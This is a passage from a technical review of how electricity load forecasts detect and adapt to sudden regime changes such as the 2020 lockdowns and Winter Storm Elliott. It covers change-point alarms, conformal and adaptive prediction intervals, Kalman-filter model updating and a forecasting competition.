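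### Errors that come in runs

Textbook thresholds usually assume independent errors with a constant spread, but load forecast errors have neither property. An unusually warm week or a local holiday can push several errors in the same direction. If errors one day apart have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.6 with each further day, the sum of seven daily errors has a standard deviation 1.7 times that of seven independent ones. A test on weekly sums designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would then raise a false alarm in about 25% of weeks.

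Hourly forecast errors are far from independent. Nikseresht calculated the range that would contain a day's total error 95% of the time if they were. The actual total fell outside that range on 48% of days in New England and 56% of days in PJM's region.

One solution is to predict each day's error from earlier ones and test only the part that remains. But after a regime change, those predictions soon include part of the shift, so less of it remains to detect. Nikseresht describes this with a memory parameter, which is 0 when errors have no long-term memory and higher when their correlations fade more slowly. The table gives the theoretical delay for a detector that averages at least five years between false alarms, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the unpredictable part of the error.

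| Memory parameter | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 days | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 67 days | 8 days |
| 0.3 | 350 days | 14 days |

A detector that ignores the memory raises alarms sooner, but many are false. In simulations with a memory parameter of 0.3, such a detector took an average of 75 days to raise a false alarm, although it was designed to average at least 200.

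The spread of the errors also changes with the seasons. Suppose the standard deviation is 1,000 MW in April and 2,500 MW in July, and an analyst uses 1,900 MW for both. An April error of 3,000 MW is 3 standard deviations but counts as only 1.6, so the CUSUM raises the alarm on day 5 instead of day 2. Under July conditions, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 940 days to about 140. Dividing each error by the standard deviation for its season corrects both problems, but estimating the seasonal standard deviations takes several years of data.

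### What happened on real electricity data

Nikseresht tested the memory-aware detector on forecasts for New England from 2008 to 2016 and for PJM's region from 2019 to 2021. The forecasts used actual temperatures, so they contained no weather-forecast errors, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. The detector raised an alarm for the pandemic on 5 April 2020, about three weeks after PJM's staff had begun adjusting their forecasts. It dated the change to 9 March and estimated a drop of 3,890 MW.

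The alarms made almost no difference to accuracy because the forecasting model already used recent errors to correct itself. PJM's average error was 2.13% with the detector and 2.12% without it. Nikseresht sees the alarms as valuable because they show operators when demand shifted and by how much.

Six of the 16 alarms match no documented event, and three of those came in PJM's three test years. With its settings, the detector should have averaged at least five years between false alarms. Some of the six may reflect real changes that nobody recorded, but the five-year figure also depends on assumptions about the forecast errors that may not hold. The detector adjusts for the usual spread of errors at each hour of the day but not in each season, which might explain two unmatched alarms in July 2021.

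López, Valero and Senabre (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting*, studied the Spanish grid, where forecast accuracy fell sharply when restrictions began. They propose a way to flag when a forecast is "out of control", a term from industrial quality control. While that state lasts, they apply a simple correction to the existing model's output, and this reduced the errors. The data, which Lopez Garcia (2025) published as *Load forecasting*, cover every day of 2019 and 2020, with 96 forecasts a day from each of three models: an autoregressive model, a neural network and a combination of both.

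The team also used published German forecasts and subtracted their average error, which wasn't zero, before the analysis. Any cumulative method needs this step. With a slack of 0.5 standard deviations, a constant bias of 0.6 would add 0.1 to the CUSUM every day and eventually raise an alarm although nothing had changed.

In *DA-LSTM*, Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023) tested alarms for deciding when to update a model. They used a year of ten-minute readings from each of nine Swedish homes and tested on the last quarter. An LSTM network forecast the next hour's load from the previous two hours. Each day, the system measured how far the distribution of that day's load differed from that of all earlier days, and updated the network if the difference was extreme compared with past differences. A higher alarm level counts more days as extreme.

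| When the network was updated | Average error | Computing cost for all nine homes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.00% | – |
| After an alarm, level 0.07 | 7.36% | €42 |
| After an alarm, level 0.10 | 6.73% | €61 |
| After an alarm, level 0.15 | 6.04% | €76 |
| Every day | 4.39% | €212 |

Updating every day was the most accurate option, so the alarms mainly saved computation. That matters for a company with a separate model for each of thousands of homes, but much less for a grid operator with a few models. DA-LSTM monitors the load instead of the forecast errors, so a change in the weather can trigger an update even when the forecast is accurate.

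In *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption* (2025), Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues compared four detectors on 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 German buildings. They trained three kinds of model on one year of data to predict quantities such as temperatures and valve positions 24 hours ahead, then ran them on a second year of data. After each alarm, they retrained the model from scratch on data since the previous alarm, using at least 28 days.

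Besides ADWIN, they tested DDM, which looks for a rise in the rate of large errors, and EDDM, which looks for shorter gaps between them. KSWIN uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the last 30 daily errors with 30 older ones. The table shows how much each detector improved accuracy over a model that was never retrained. The ranges cover the three kinds of model, and negative values mean accuracy got worse.

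| Detector | Air handling units | Boilers | Heat exchangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | +14% to +26% | −27% to +6% | +28% to +35% |
| DDM | −11% to +12% | −23% to +8% | +27% to +35% |
| EDDM | −75% to −55% | −37% to −3% | +16% to +36% |
| KSWIN | +7% to +10% | −31% to −4% | +9% to +31% |

The boiler models were already accurate, and retraining them on a shorter stretch of recent data usually made them worse. Such results are a good reason to separate the decision to raise an alarm from the decision about how to respond, as the software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) does.

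Detector rankings also vary between studies. Derzsi and colleagues cite a comparison in which Page–Hinkley and KSWIN did best on artificial data, while EDDM was among the best on real bicycle-hire data. In another comparison, on electricity demand in university buildings, retraining every 24 hours gave the best results, but KSWIN came close with less than half as many retrainings. An operator therefore has to test detectors on past forecasts from its own grid rather than choose one from published rankings alone.

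### A lockdown lasts long enough, a storm does not

PJM's own figures allow a rough comparison between the lockdown and Winter Storm Elliott. Its average peak error of 1.87% in January 2026 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3% if errors follow a bell curve. In the first days of the lockdown, peaks were about 5% lower than expected, or roughly 2 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would have raised an alarm on day 4, in time for the forecast for day 6. The restrictions lasted for weeks, so the alarm would have come early enough to provide most of its benefit.

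During Elliott, the forecast errors were 6.6% on 23 December and 7.2% on 24 December, each about 3 standard deviations. The CUSUM would have reached 2.3 after the first day and 4.9 after the second, just short of an alarm. With a threshold of 4, the alarm would have come at the end of 24 December, after the storm's two worst days, and the first forecast it could have changed would have been the one for 26 December.

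A late alarm can do harm if the forecaster responds by shifting later forecasts. Nikseresht's detector raised an alarm on 29 August 2011, after Tropical Storm Irene had cut power across New England, and lowered its estimate of demand by 1,100 MW. It didn't detect the recovery until 8 September, which it then dated to 1 September, so the correction stayed in place for a week too long.

During a storm, dispatchers can still respond to hourly forecast errors by using reserves and demand response, but by then it is too late to call on plants that need a day's notice.

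## Do prediction intervals widen when conditions are new?

In a two-day storm, an alarm based on forecast errors comes too late to change the forecasts that matter. A prediction interval, the range that should contain the load with a stated probability, could warn operators a day ahead if it widened whenever conditions were unfamiliar. Most intervals widen too little because the model estimates its uncertainty from the same past data as the forecast. Some methods widen the interval after actual loads start to fall outside it.

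### How a model produces a range

A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Load should fall below the first on 5% of days and below the second on 95% of days. Quantile regression trains a model to predict such a quantile directly by minimizing the pinball loss. For quantile level q, actual load y and predicted quantile ŷ, the loss is:

ρ_q(y, ŷ) = q × (y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) if y < ŷ

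For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each megawatt the load is above the prediction and 0.05 for each megawatt it is below. If the prediction is 110,000 MW, a load of 112,000 MW gives a loss of 1,900 and a load of 108,000 MW gives a loss of 100. Raising the prediction lowers the average loss as long as more than 5% of loads lie above it, so the average loss is lowest at the true 95% quantile.

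Grid operators need much more extreme quantiles than that. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) reports that Great Britain holds enough reserve for all but four hours a year, or a level of 99.95%.

A model can also predict a full distribution, such as a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation for each hour. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) did this for France's national load, with a standard deviation that depended on the temperature, cloud cover, season and holidays. Compared with a simpler bell curve, this cut the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile. The average score over 99 quantiles improved by only 1.2%, so a score averaged over all quantiles is a poor measure of accuracy at the extremes.

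### Average coverage and coverage on extreme days

Average coverage is measured over all days, while conditional coverage is measured only over days of a certain kind, such as those colder than 10°F. Suppose that in one year a 90% interval contains the load on 328 of 355 ordinary days and on none of the ten coldest days. Its average coverage is 328/365, or about 90%, as intended, but its conditional coverage on those ten days is zero.

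British electricity prices spike more sharply than load. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) tested several models on a full year of British day-ahead prices in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*. A standard linear benchmark came closest to the 90% target, with intervals that contained the actual price 89.3% of the time on average. In hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour, they contained it 6% of the time. There were only 52 such hours in 2025, too few to affect the average much.

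That 6% is partly due to how the hours were chosen. If price spikes were completely unpredictable, even a perfect forecast's intervals would miss nearly all of them, because an interval that leaves out the highest 5% of outcomes must miss the most extreme prices. A fairer test would pick days by something known beforehand, such as the temperature forecast. Still, other models in the same study covered far more of the spikes, so the benchmark's failure was at least partly avoidable.

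### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Load still differs by a few hundred megawatts between two days with the same weather and the same place in the calendar, and no amount of training data would change that. A forecast can also be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar days to estimate how load responds, which is called epistemic uncertainty. New conditions mainly increase epistemic uncertainty.

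An ensemble offers a way to estimate both. If each member *k* predicts a load ŷₖ with a noise variance σₖ², then:

total variance = (average of σₖ²) + (variance of the ŷₖ)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and the ensemble members' forecasts have a standard deviation of 500 MW, the total standard deviation is √(1,000² + 500²) ≈ 1,120 MW. The members' forecasts should differ more in unfamiliar conditions, where there is no training data to make them agree.

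Like the model versions that D3M compares, the ensemble members can still agree and all be wrong. On the hypothetical grid, the coldest recorded hour was 10°F, and heat pumps switch to backup heating below 5°F. Suppose an operator trains five networks on the same three years of data, each from a different random start, and they learn slopes between 97 and 103 MW per degree. At −5°F their forecasts range from 13,455 to 13,545 MW, a spread of 90 MW. The actual load is 15,000 MW, so every forecast is at least 1,455 MW too low. The spread reflects how precisely the data determine the slope, assuming that load keeps following a straight line. Adding fifty more networks trained on the same data would not help, because none would have any data on the backup heaters.

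Disagreement between forecasts is more useful when they draw on different information. The French forecasters had three weather forecasts, and the loads predicted from them diverged much more on some days than on others. Before they used this divergence, their pinball loss at the 99% quantile was 11% lower than that of a model using one weather forecast. Adding the divergence as an input to the predicted spread made it 17% lower. The model's uncertainty estimate hardly changed over time, and using differences in that estimate brought no further gain. PJM also buys three weather forecasts, so it could measure the same divergence. That would help on days when the weather is hard to predict, but less in a storm like Elliott, when forecasters agreed that severe cold was coming and the uncertainty was about how demand would respond.

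Learned quantiles extrapolate badly for a related reason. If three years of data contain six very cold days, the expected number above the true 95% quantile is 0.3, so the data contain almost no information about that quantile in extreme cold. The model instead applies the spread it learned on milder days. If errors on those days were mostly within 500 MW, the interval at −5°F will be about as narrow, even if its center is far off.

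A quantile regression forest has a stricter limit, because its upper quantile can never exceed the highest outcome in the training data. It uses many decision trees to find past cases with similar inputs, then takes the quantiles from the actual outcomes of those cases. Relying on past outcomes is a serious weakness when the load is unprecedented, but it helps when an extreme event resembles an earlier one. In the British price data, the forest's intervals covered 71% of hours above £200, compared with 12% for an LSTM, which had learned a smooth distribution that left out most spikes.

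### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Split conformal prediction sets the width of any forecasting model's prediction intervals using the model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. The analyst fits the model on one part of the past data and calculates the size of its error, |y − ŷ|, on each of the *n* remaining days, the calibration set. For a permitted miss rate α, the analyst picks the *k*-th smallest error, E, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The interval for a new day is ŷ − E to ŷ + E.

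The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The interval contains the actual load if the new error takes one of the first k places, which happens with probability k / (n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, k is 90 and the probability is 90 / 100. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, because a poor model gets a wide interval. Conformal test martingales use the same ranks to detect a change.

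Load forecast errors aren't exchangeable, because large errors tend to follow other large errors. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) show in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* that this alone need not do much harm. They built 90% intervals around the day-ahead forecasts published by New York's grid operator. For each forecast, they used the previous two years of data for calibration and the two years before those for training. From January 2014 to August 2026, the intervals contained 89.5% of 111,010 hourly loads. But coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019, so loads fell outside the intervals about two and a half times as often in 2016 as in 2019.

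The theory behind that result allows dependence between days but assumes that the overall distribution stays the same. A storm or a lockdown breaks that assumption. A standard deviation of 2.3% for PJM's peak errors would give a 90% interval of ±3.8%, both on an ordinary Friday in November and on 23 December 2022. On the December date, the interval around PJM's forecast would have run from about 122,100 to 131,800 MW, but the actual peak was 136,010 MW.

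A variant called conformalized quantile regression starts from learned quantiles, so its intervals can be wider on some days than on others, but the conformal correction moves the bounds by the same amount every day. Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that this method restored average coverage for British prices but raised coverage of prices above £200 to only 19%. Combining the LSTM with the forest and the linear benchmark raised it to 65% without widening the average interval. Nearly all of that gain came from pairing the LSTM with the forest, which fail in different ways. Adding the benchmark left the results for spikes unchanged.

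### Adaptive intervals widen after a miss

If the errors have changed, an analyst can adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. A lower αₜ makes the next interval wider. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss.

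Three straight misses lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. When αₜ is negative, the interval would have to contain more than 100% of outcomes, so it becomes unbounded and includes every possible load. An unbounded interval can't miss, so αₜ then rises by 0.005 a day and the interval stays unbounded for a week. An unbounded interval reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, but a dispatcher can't calculate reserves from it.

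The next table applies the method to a lockdown in which load is 5% below the forecast every day. It starts from PJM's ±3.8% interval and assumes bell-shaped calibration errors. Because of the forecast deadline, each miss first affects the interval two days later.

| Day of lockdown | Misses counted so far | αₜ | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | ±3.8% | Miss |
| 2 | 0 | 0.100 | ±3.8% | Miss |
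| 3 | 1 | 0.055 | ±4.4% | Miss |
| 4 | 2 | 0.010 | ±5.9% | Covered |
| 5 | 3 | −0.035 | Unbounded | Covered |

The interval is wide enough by day 4, but the miss from day 3 hasn't been counted yet. Once it is, the interval becomes useless for a week. A smaller γ avoids this overshoot but adapts more slowly. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the interval would become unbounded only after 23 straight misses.

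During Elliott, the method would not have widened the interval until the forecast for 25 December. PJM settled its forecast for 24 December before the evening peak of the 23rd, so the interval for the 24th would still have been ±3.8%. Its upper limit would have been about 126,300 MW, below the actual peak of 131,113 MW.

Gibbs and Candès prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, including one with sudden shifts. Because αₜ rises whenever it is negative and falls whenever it exceeds 1, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* days then shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most:

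(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 19 / T, so the miss rate over a year must lie between about 5% and 15%. Over a month, the formula allows a difference of 63 percentage points, which guarantees nothing useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. An analyst could satisfy it with an unbounded interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the misses fall in storms.

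### How adaptive methods did on electricity data

Adaptive methods usually restore average coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) tested intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes on electricity data. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 70%, and the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès covered 89%. Later research has mostly tried to make the intervals narrower at the same coverage. For example, *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several adaptive rules to do this for electricity demand in the Chinese city of Ordos.

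Unbounded intervals occur in practice too. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. DtACI, a method that adjusts how fast it adapts, had an average coverage of 94% and an ordinary median width, but its average width was infinite because some intervals were unbounded. It missed at most six times in a row, which is three hours. Across the six methods, the longest run of misses ranged from one to seven.

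Prediction intervals for one data center stayed narrow after conditions changed. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tests forecasts made after use of the center's computers rose in mid-May, about 61% of the way through the training period. A model built from decision trees produced 90% intervals that covered only 82%, 74% and 63% of outcomes in three forecasting tasks. Its intervals for the next 24 hours were half as wide as those of a temporal convolutional network. Correcting the intervals as new outcomes arrived raised coverage to between 87% and 88% in all three tasks. The same correction widened the convolutional network's intervals but barely changed their coverage, so it has a small drawback when a model has already adjusted to the new conditions.

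De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues update the quantiles themselves. After each outcome, they move the quantile regression's coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the pinball loss. If the 95% quantile is modeled as a single number, a load above that number raises it by 0.95 of a step, and a load below lowers it by 0.05 of a step. Adaptive conformal inference uses nearly the same rule, and in both, the response comes after the miss.

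They tested it on 14 British regions, where they forecast demand minus local wind and solar output, and on seven large American cities. The table gives the pinball loss averaged over many quantiles, relative to how much the load varies. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US cities 2020 | US cities 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing updated | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
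| Central forecast updated | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Central forecast and quantiles updated | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The model that never changed got much worse during the pandemic and worse still a year later. In Britain, most of the improvement came from updating the central forecast. In the American cities, a well-adapted central forecast with fixed quantiles around it still did badly. The difference might be because the pandemic affected city life more, as the team suggests, but the two data sets also differ in other ways. For instance, the American forecasts were daily and could use the previous day's load, while the British ones were half-hourly and had a one-day delay.

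These are yearly averages, so they measure adaptation to a lasting change and give little information about single days. The British quantiles also ran only from 2.5% to 97.5%, well short of the 99.95% level used for reserves. The team calls adaptive estimation of extreme values a very challenging open problem.

*Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) also lets the system choose which quantiles bound the interval. A 90% interval can run from the 2% to the 92% quantile instead of from 5% to 95%, and when the distribution is lopsided, a well-chosen pair gives a narrower interval. These intervals performed better under concept drift than those of models trained only once. For a grid, though, the narrowest interval isn't always the most useful, because the dangerous misses are those where load exceeds the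 upper bound.

### Tests on extreme days

Few load studies look at extreme days separately. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, designed a model called AdaCNP for days with few precedents. It is a version of a conditional neural process, which turns each past day into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict a mean and a variance for each hour of the new day. A plain average lets the many ordinary days drown out the few relevant ones. AdaCNP therefore scores how similar each past day *i* is to the new one and weights it by:

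wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity score, and a smaller τ puts more weight on the closest matches. The weights always add up to 1, even if no past day is at all similar, so you can't tell from the weights alone that a day has no precedent.

On extreme days in PJM data, AdaCNP had a 4% lower mean squared error than the version with a plain average (0.95 against 0.99) and a 1.3% lower pinball loss. On a second data set, from New England, its pinball loss was 2.4% lower. Hu and colleagues report that squared error fell by over 22% there, but based on their rounded figures, 0.10 and 0.11, the reduction could be at most 17%.

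The experiment doesn't show whether the intervals widened enough, because Hu and colleagues don't report coverage. They present three extreme days on which AdaCNP's intervals were narrow and treat this as a sign of well-placed confidence. Three examples can't establish that, because an overconfident model would also produce narrow intervals. Hu and colleagues also identified extreme days by comparing each day's load with loads from the week before and the week after, so a forecaster could not have known beforehand which days would count as extreme.

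Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, do report coverage, and their results are much more encouraging. Their network varies its weights at random, makes many forecasts for the same day and uses their spread to set the interval. Its 90% intervals covered 89.6% of outcomes in heatwaves and 90.1% in cold snaps, compared with 64.7% and 67.2% for an LSTM. They conclude that the intervals widen for unfamiliar inputs. However, one passage of the paper's literature review is meaningless, which is a reason to treat the paper's figures with caution. The heatwaves in the test data may also resemble earlier ones in the training data, in which case good coverage would not show how the intervals behave in an unprecedented storm.

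### Calibration under shift in other fields

Image classifiers have provided more evidence, because researchers can alter the images and still know the correct labels. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to standard image collections, and also tested text and advertising data. With every method tested, the models' stated confidence became less reliable as the shift grew. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

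They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The analyst chooses the constant using familiar data, much as conformal prediction chooses the width of its intervals. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but poorly under large shifts.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on real changes, such as different hospital scanners and new locations. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several adapted models worked best. For single models, including a few unrelated images when choosing the calibration correction helped most. Improving calibration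 under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so an operator who judges intervals by ordinary days may reject the ones that would do best in a storm.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that corrections chosen on familiar data can leave recent image models worse calibrated under severe shifts than no correction would. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after), and ensembles helped only partly.

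Using a Gaussian process as the final layer helped more. This method's stated uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data, and it roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. That result alone is not enough reason for load forecasters to adopt Gaussian processes. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary Gaussian process had a mean squared error about 80 times that of AdaCNP on PJM's extreme days.

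## How can a forecast be corrected while the new regime is unfolding?

Wider intervals give an operator a reason to hold more reserve, but they don't correct the central forecast, which can err in the same direction for weeks during a lockdown. Forecasters can shorten this period by updating the model after each new error, if they can judge how much of the error will last.

### Updating the French model

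Obst and colleagues tested this on French load, starting from the kind of generalized additive model that EDF uses:

load = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + noise

Each f is the curve for one input. The team fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

A few days of lockdown provided too little data to refit all the curves, so the team kept them fixed and multiplied each by an adjustable factor. This left only about ten numbers to update. A Kalman filter, which tracks a drifting quantity from noisy measurements, adjusted these factors after each new observation.

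The simplest version has one multiplier, θ, on the whole normal forecast x. The filter also keeps a variance P, which expresses how uncertain θ is. The analyst sets the variance of ordinary noise, σ², and the variance of the multiplier's daily drift, Q. When the actual load y arrives, the update is:

G = Px² / (Px² + σ²)

new θ = θ + G × (y − θx) / x

new P = (1 − G) × P + Q

G is the share of the error that the filter treats as lasting. Suppose the normal forecast is 100,000 MW, ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, the multiplier θ is 1 with a standard deviation of 1%, and Q is 0.00002. In gigawatts, Px² is 1 and σ² is 4, so G is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A lockdown then cuts load to 90,000 MW. The multiplier falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, and the next forecast is 98,000 MW. If load stays at 90,000 MW, the forecast after that is 96,400 MW. The new P is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.0001,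 the same as before, so G stays at 0.2.

A larger Q makes the filter adapt faster but also follow more of the noise. The table gives the results for this example, excluding the extra day that the forecast deadline adds.

| Assumed daily drift in θ (standard deviation) | Share of each error corrected | Error left after 5 updates in a lockdown | Standard deviation of errors in normal times | Error caused by a one-day drop of 10,000 MW, on the next day |
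|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 7,740 MW | 2,030 MW | 500 MW |
| 0.45% | 20% | 3,280 MW | 2,110 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1.4% | 50% | 310 MW | 2,310 MW | 5,000 MW |

The fastest filter removes nearly all of the lockdown error within a week. In normal times, it adds only about 300 MW of error compared with a perfectly known multiplier, but a single odd day adds much more.

A badly chosen drift rate can increase error far more when a model has hundreds of coefficients. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) reports a test on hourly load in which a tenfold increase in the assumed rate more than quadrupled a Kalman filter's squared error. By the last third of the test, the two settings were almost equally accurate.

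P and G don't depend on how large the errors are, so an ordinary Kalman filter doesn't adapt any faster when a lockdown begins. Obst and colleagues therefore added a "break", a large one-time increase in the variance on the first day of lockdown, which only works if someone supplies the date. In the example, raising the standard deviation of θ from 1% to 10% lifts G to 0.96, and a single update brings the forecast down to about 90,400 MW. G then drops to about 0.5 at the next update and keeps falling.

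### Fine-tuning, and a week's warning from Italy

The team also tried fine-tuning, which changes the curves themselves. It starts from the old coefficients, takes 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fit the latest data better, and stops before the coefficients have changed much. Nearly all the change was in the coefficients on recent load. The weight on the previous day's load fell for Mondays and rose for Saturdays, because demand was rising less than usual after the weekend and dropping less than usual going into it.

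Neither method can help on the first day of a lockdown, because there are no lockdown errors to learn from yet. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before French behavior changed. The team fine-tuned an Italian model on data up to 15 March, scaled the resulting changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian consumption, and added them to the French coefficients. On the first two days, this forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unchanged model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break.

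| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, not updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes transferred from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
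| Weighted combination of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Italian correction was useful as a stopgap until French data arrived, but it soon became outdated. Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period applying the transferred changes produced about twice the error of making no correction.

The Saturday model was poor on its own, but leaving it out would have raised the combination's error in the first month to 3.01%. It forecast too little load while most of the other models forecast too much, so their errors partly offset each other. Like PJM's ensemble, the combination can't correct an error that all its models share.

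Even the lowest error for the first month was nearly twice the pre-lockdown error. The study used actual temperatures instead of forecast temperatures, so the errors in daily operation would have been larger.

Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, removed the need for a break date. They prove that the extra loss from a correction with a memory of *h* days is at most about:

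C₁dT / h + C₂hV

Here *d* is the number of coefficients, *T* the number of days, V the total distance the ideal coefficients move, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Shortening the memory increases the first term and decreases the second. The best *h* is proportional to √(dT/V), so the best memory is half as long if the ideal coefficients move four times as far, but nobody knows V beforehand.

Their method therefore runs 16 corrections in parallel. Fifteen have memories of 20 to 5,000 days, and one has unlimited memory. Each can add or subtract a constant, so a corrected forecast can fall outside the range of the original forecasts. The method then weights the corrected forecasts and the seven original ones by recent accuracy. On French daily load from January 2019 to January 2021, this cut the root mean squared error by 34.7% compared with combining the original forecasts alone. Like the earlier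 study, this test used actual temperatures.

### A competition on post-lockdown data

Researchers ran most of these tests when they already knew how demand had behaved. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that came closer to daily operation, run through the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort. Entrants forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed metropolitan area for 30 days in January and February 2021, from 16 to 40 hours ahead, and received new data after each submission. Of 239 registrants, 37 teams entered the evaluation and 20 finished.

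The benchmark repeated the load from the most recent complete weekday, Saturday or Sunday, and only nine teams clearly beat it. In the leaderboard Farrokhabadi published in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the winners had an average error of 10.8 MW, around 1% of the average load of about 1,100 MW, while the benchmark's error was 15.5 MW. The second- and third-place entries had errors of 11.8 and 11.9 MW, too close to separate over 30 days.

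De Vilmarest and Goude, two members of the French team, won the competition. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes how they applied Kalman filters to several models, including a small neural network in which they froze every layer except the last. The table shows the average error in MW for different assumptions about how the coefficients change.

| Assumption | Additive model | Neural network |
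|---|---|---|
| Coefficients never updated | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Constant, estimated from all data so far | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Constant except for a break on 1 March 2020 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drifting at a rate estimated before 2020 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Drifting at a rate chosen on 2020 data | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drifting at a rate the filter estimates as it runs | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Some adaptive methods did worse than not adapting at all. A filter that kept its coefficients constant except for one break was the best single model in France from mid-April to June 2020, with an error of 1.59%. In the competition, the same assumption gave the worst results in the table, probably because it gave a day in the spring lockdown as much weight as a day in the latest winter week. A filter that estimated its own drift rate did nearly as well as one with the best fixed rate, and nobody had to know that rate beforehand.

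The winning pair also adjusted their method by hand during the competition, for example by switching to whichever model had done best in the past week. They calculate that keeping their first strategy would have reduced their error from 10.84 MW to 10.51 MW. They had the same problem as a filter with too short a memory, because they were reacting to only a few days of results.

The competition provides little evidence about the first days of a shock, because every team had about ten months of pandemic data. Farrokhabadi and colleagues note this limit and add that large combinations of models are expensive to maintain. The third-placed entry, described in Ziel's *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition* (2022), was another such combination.

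### Continual learning in Melbourne

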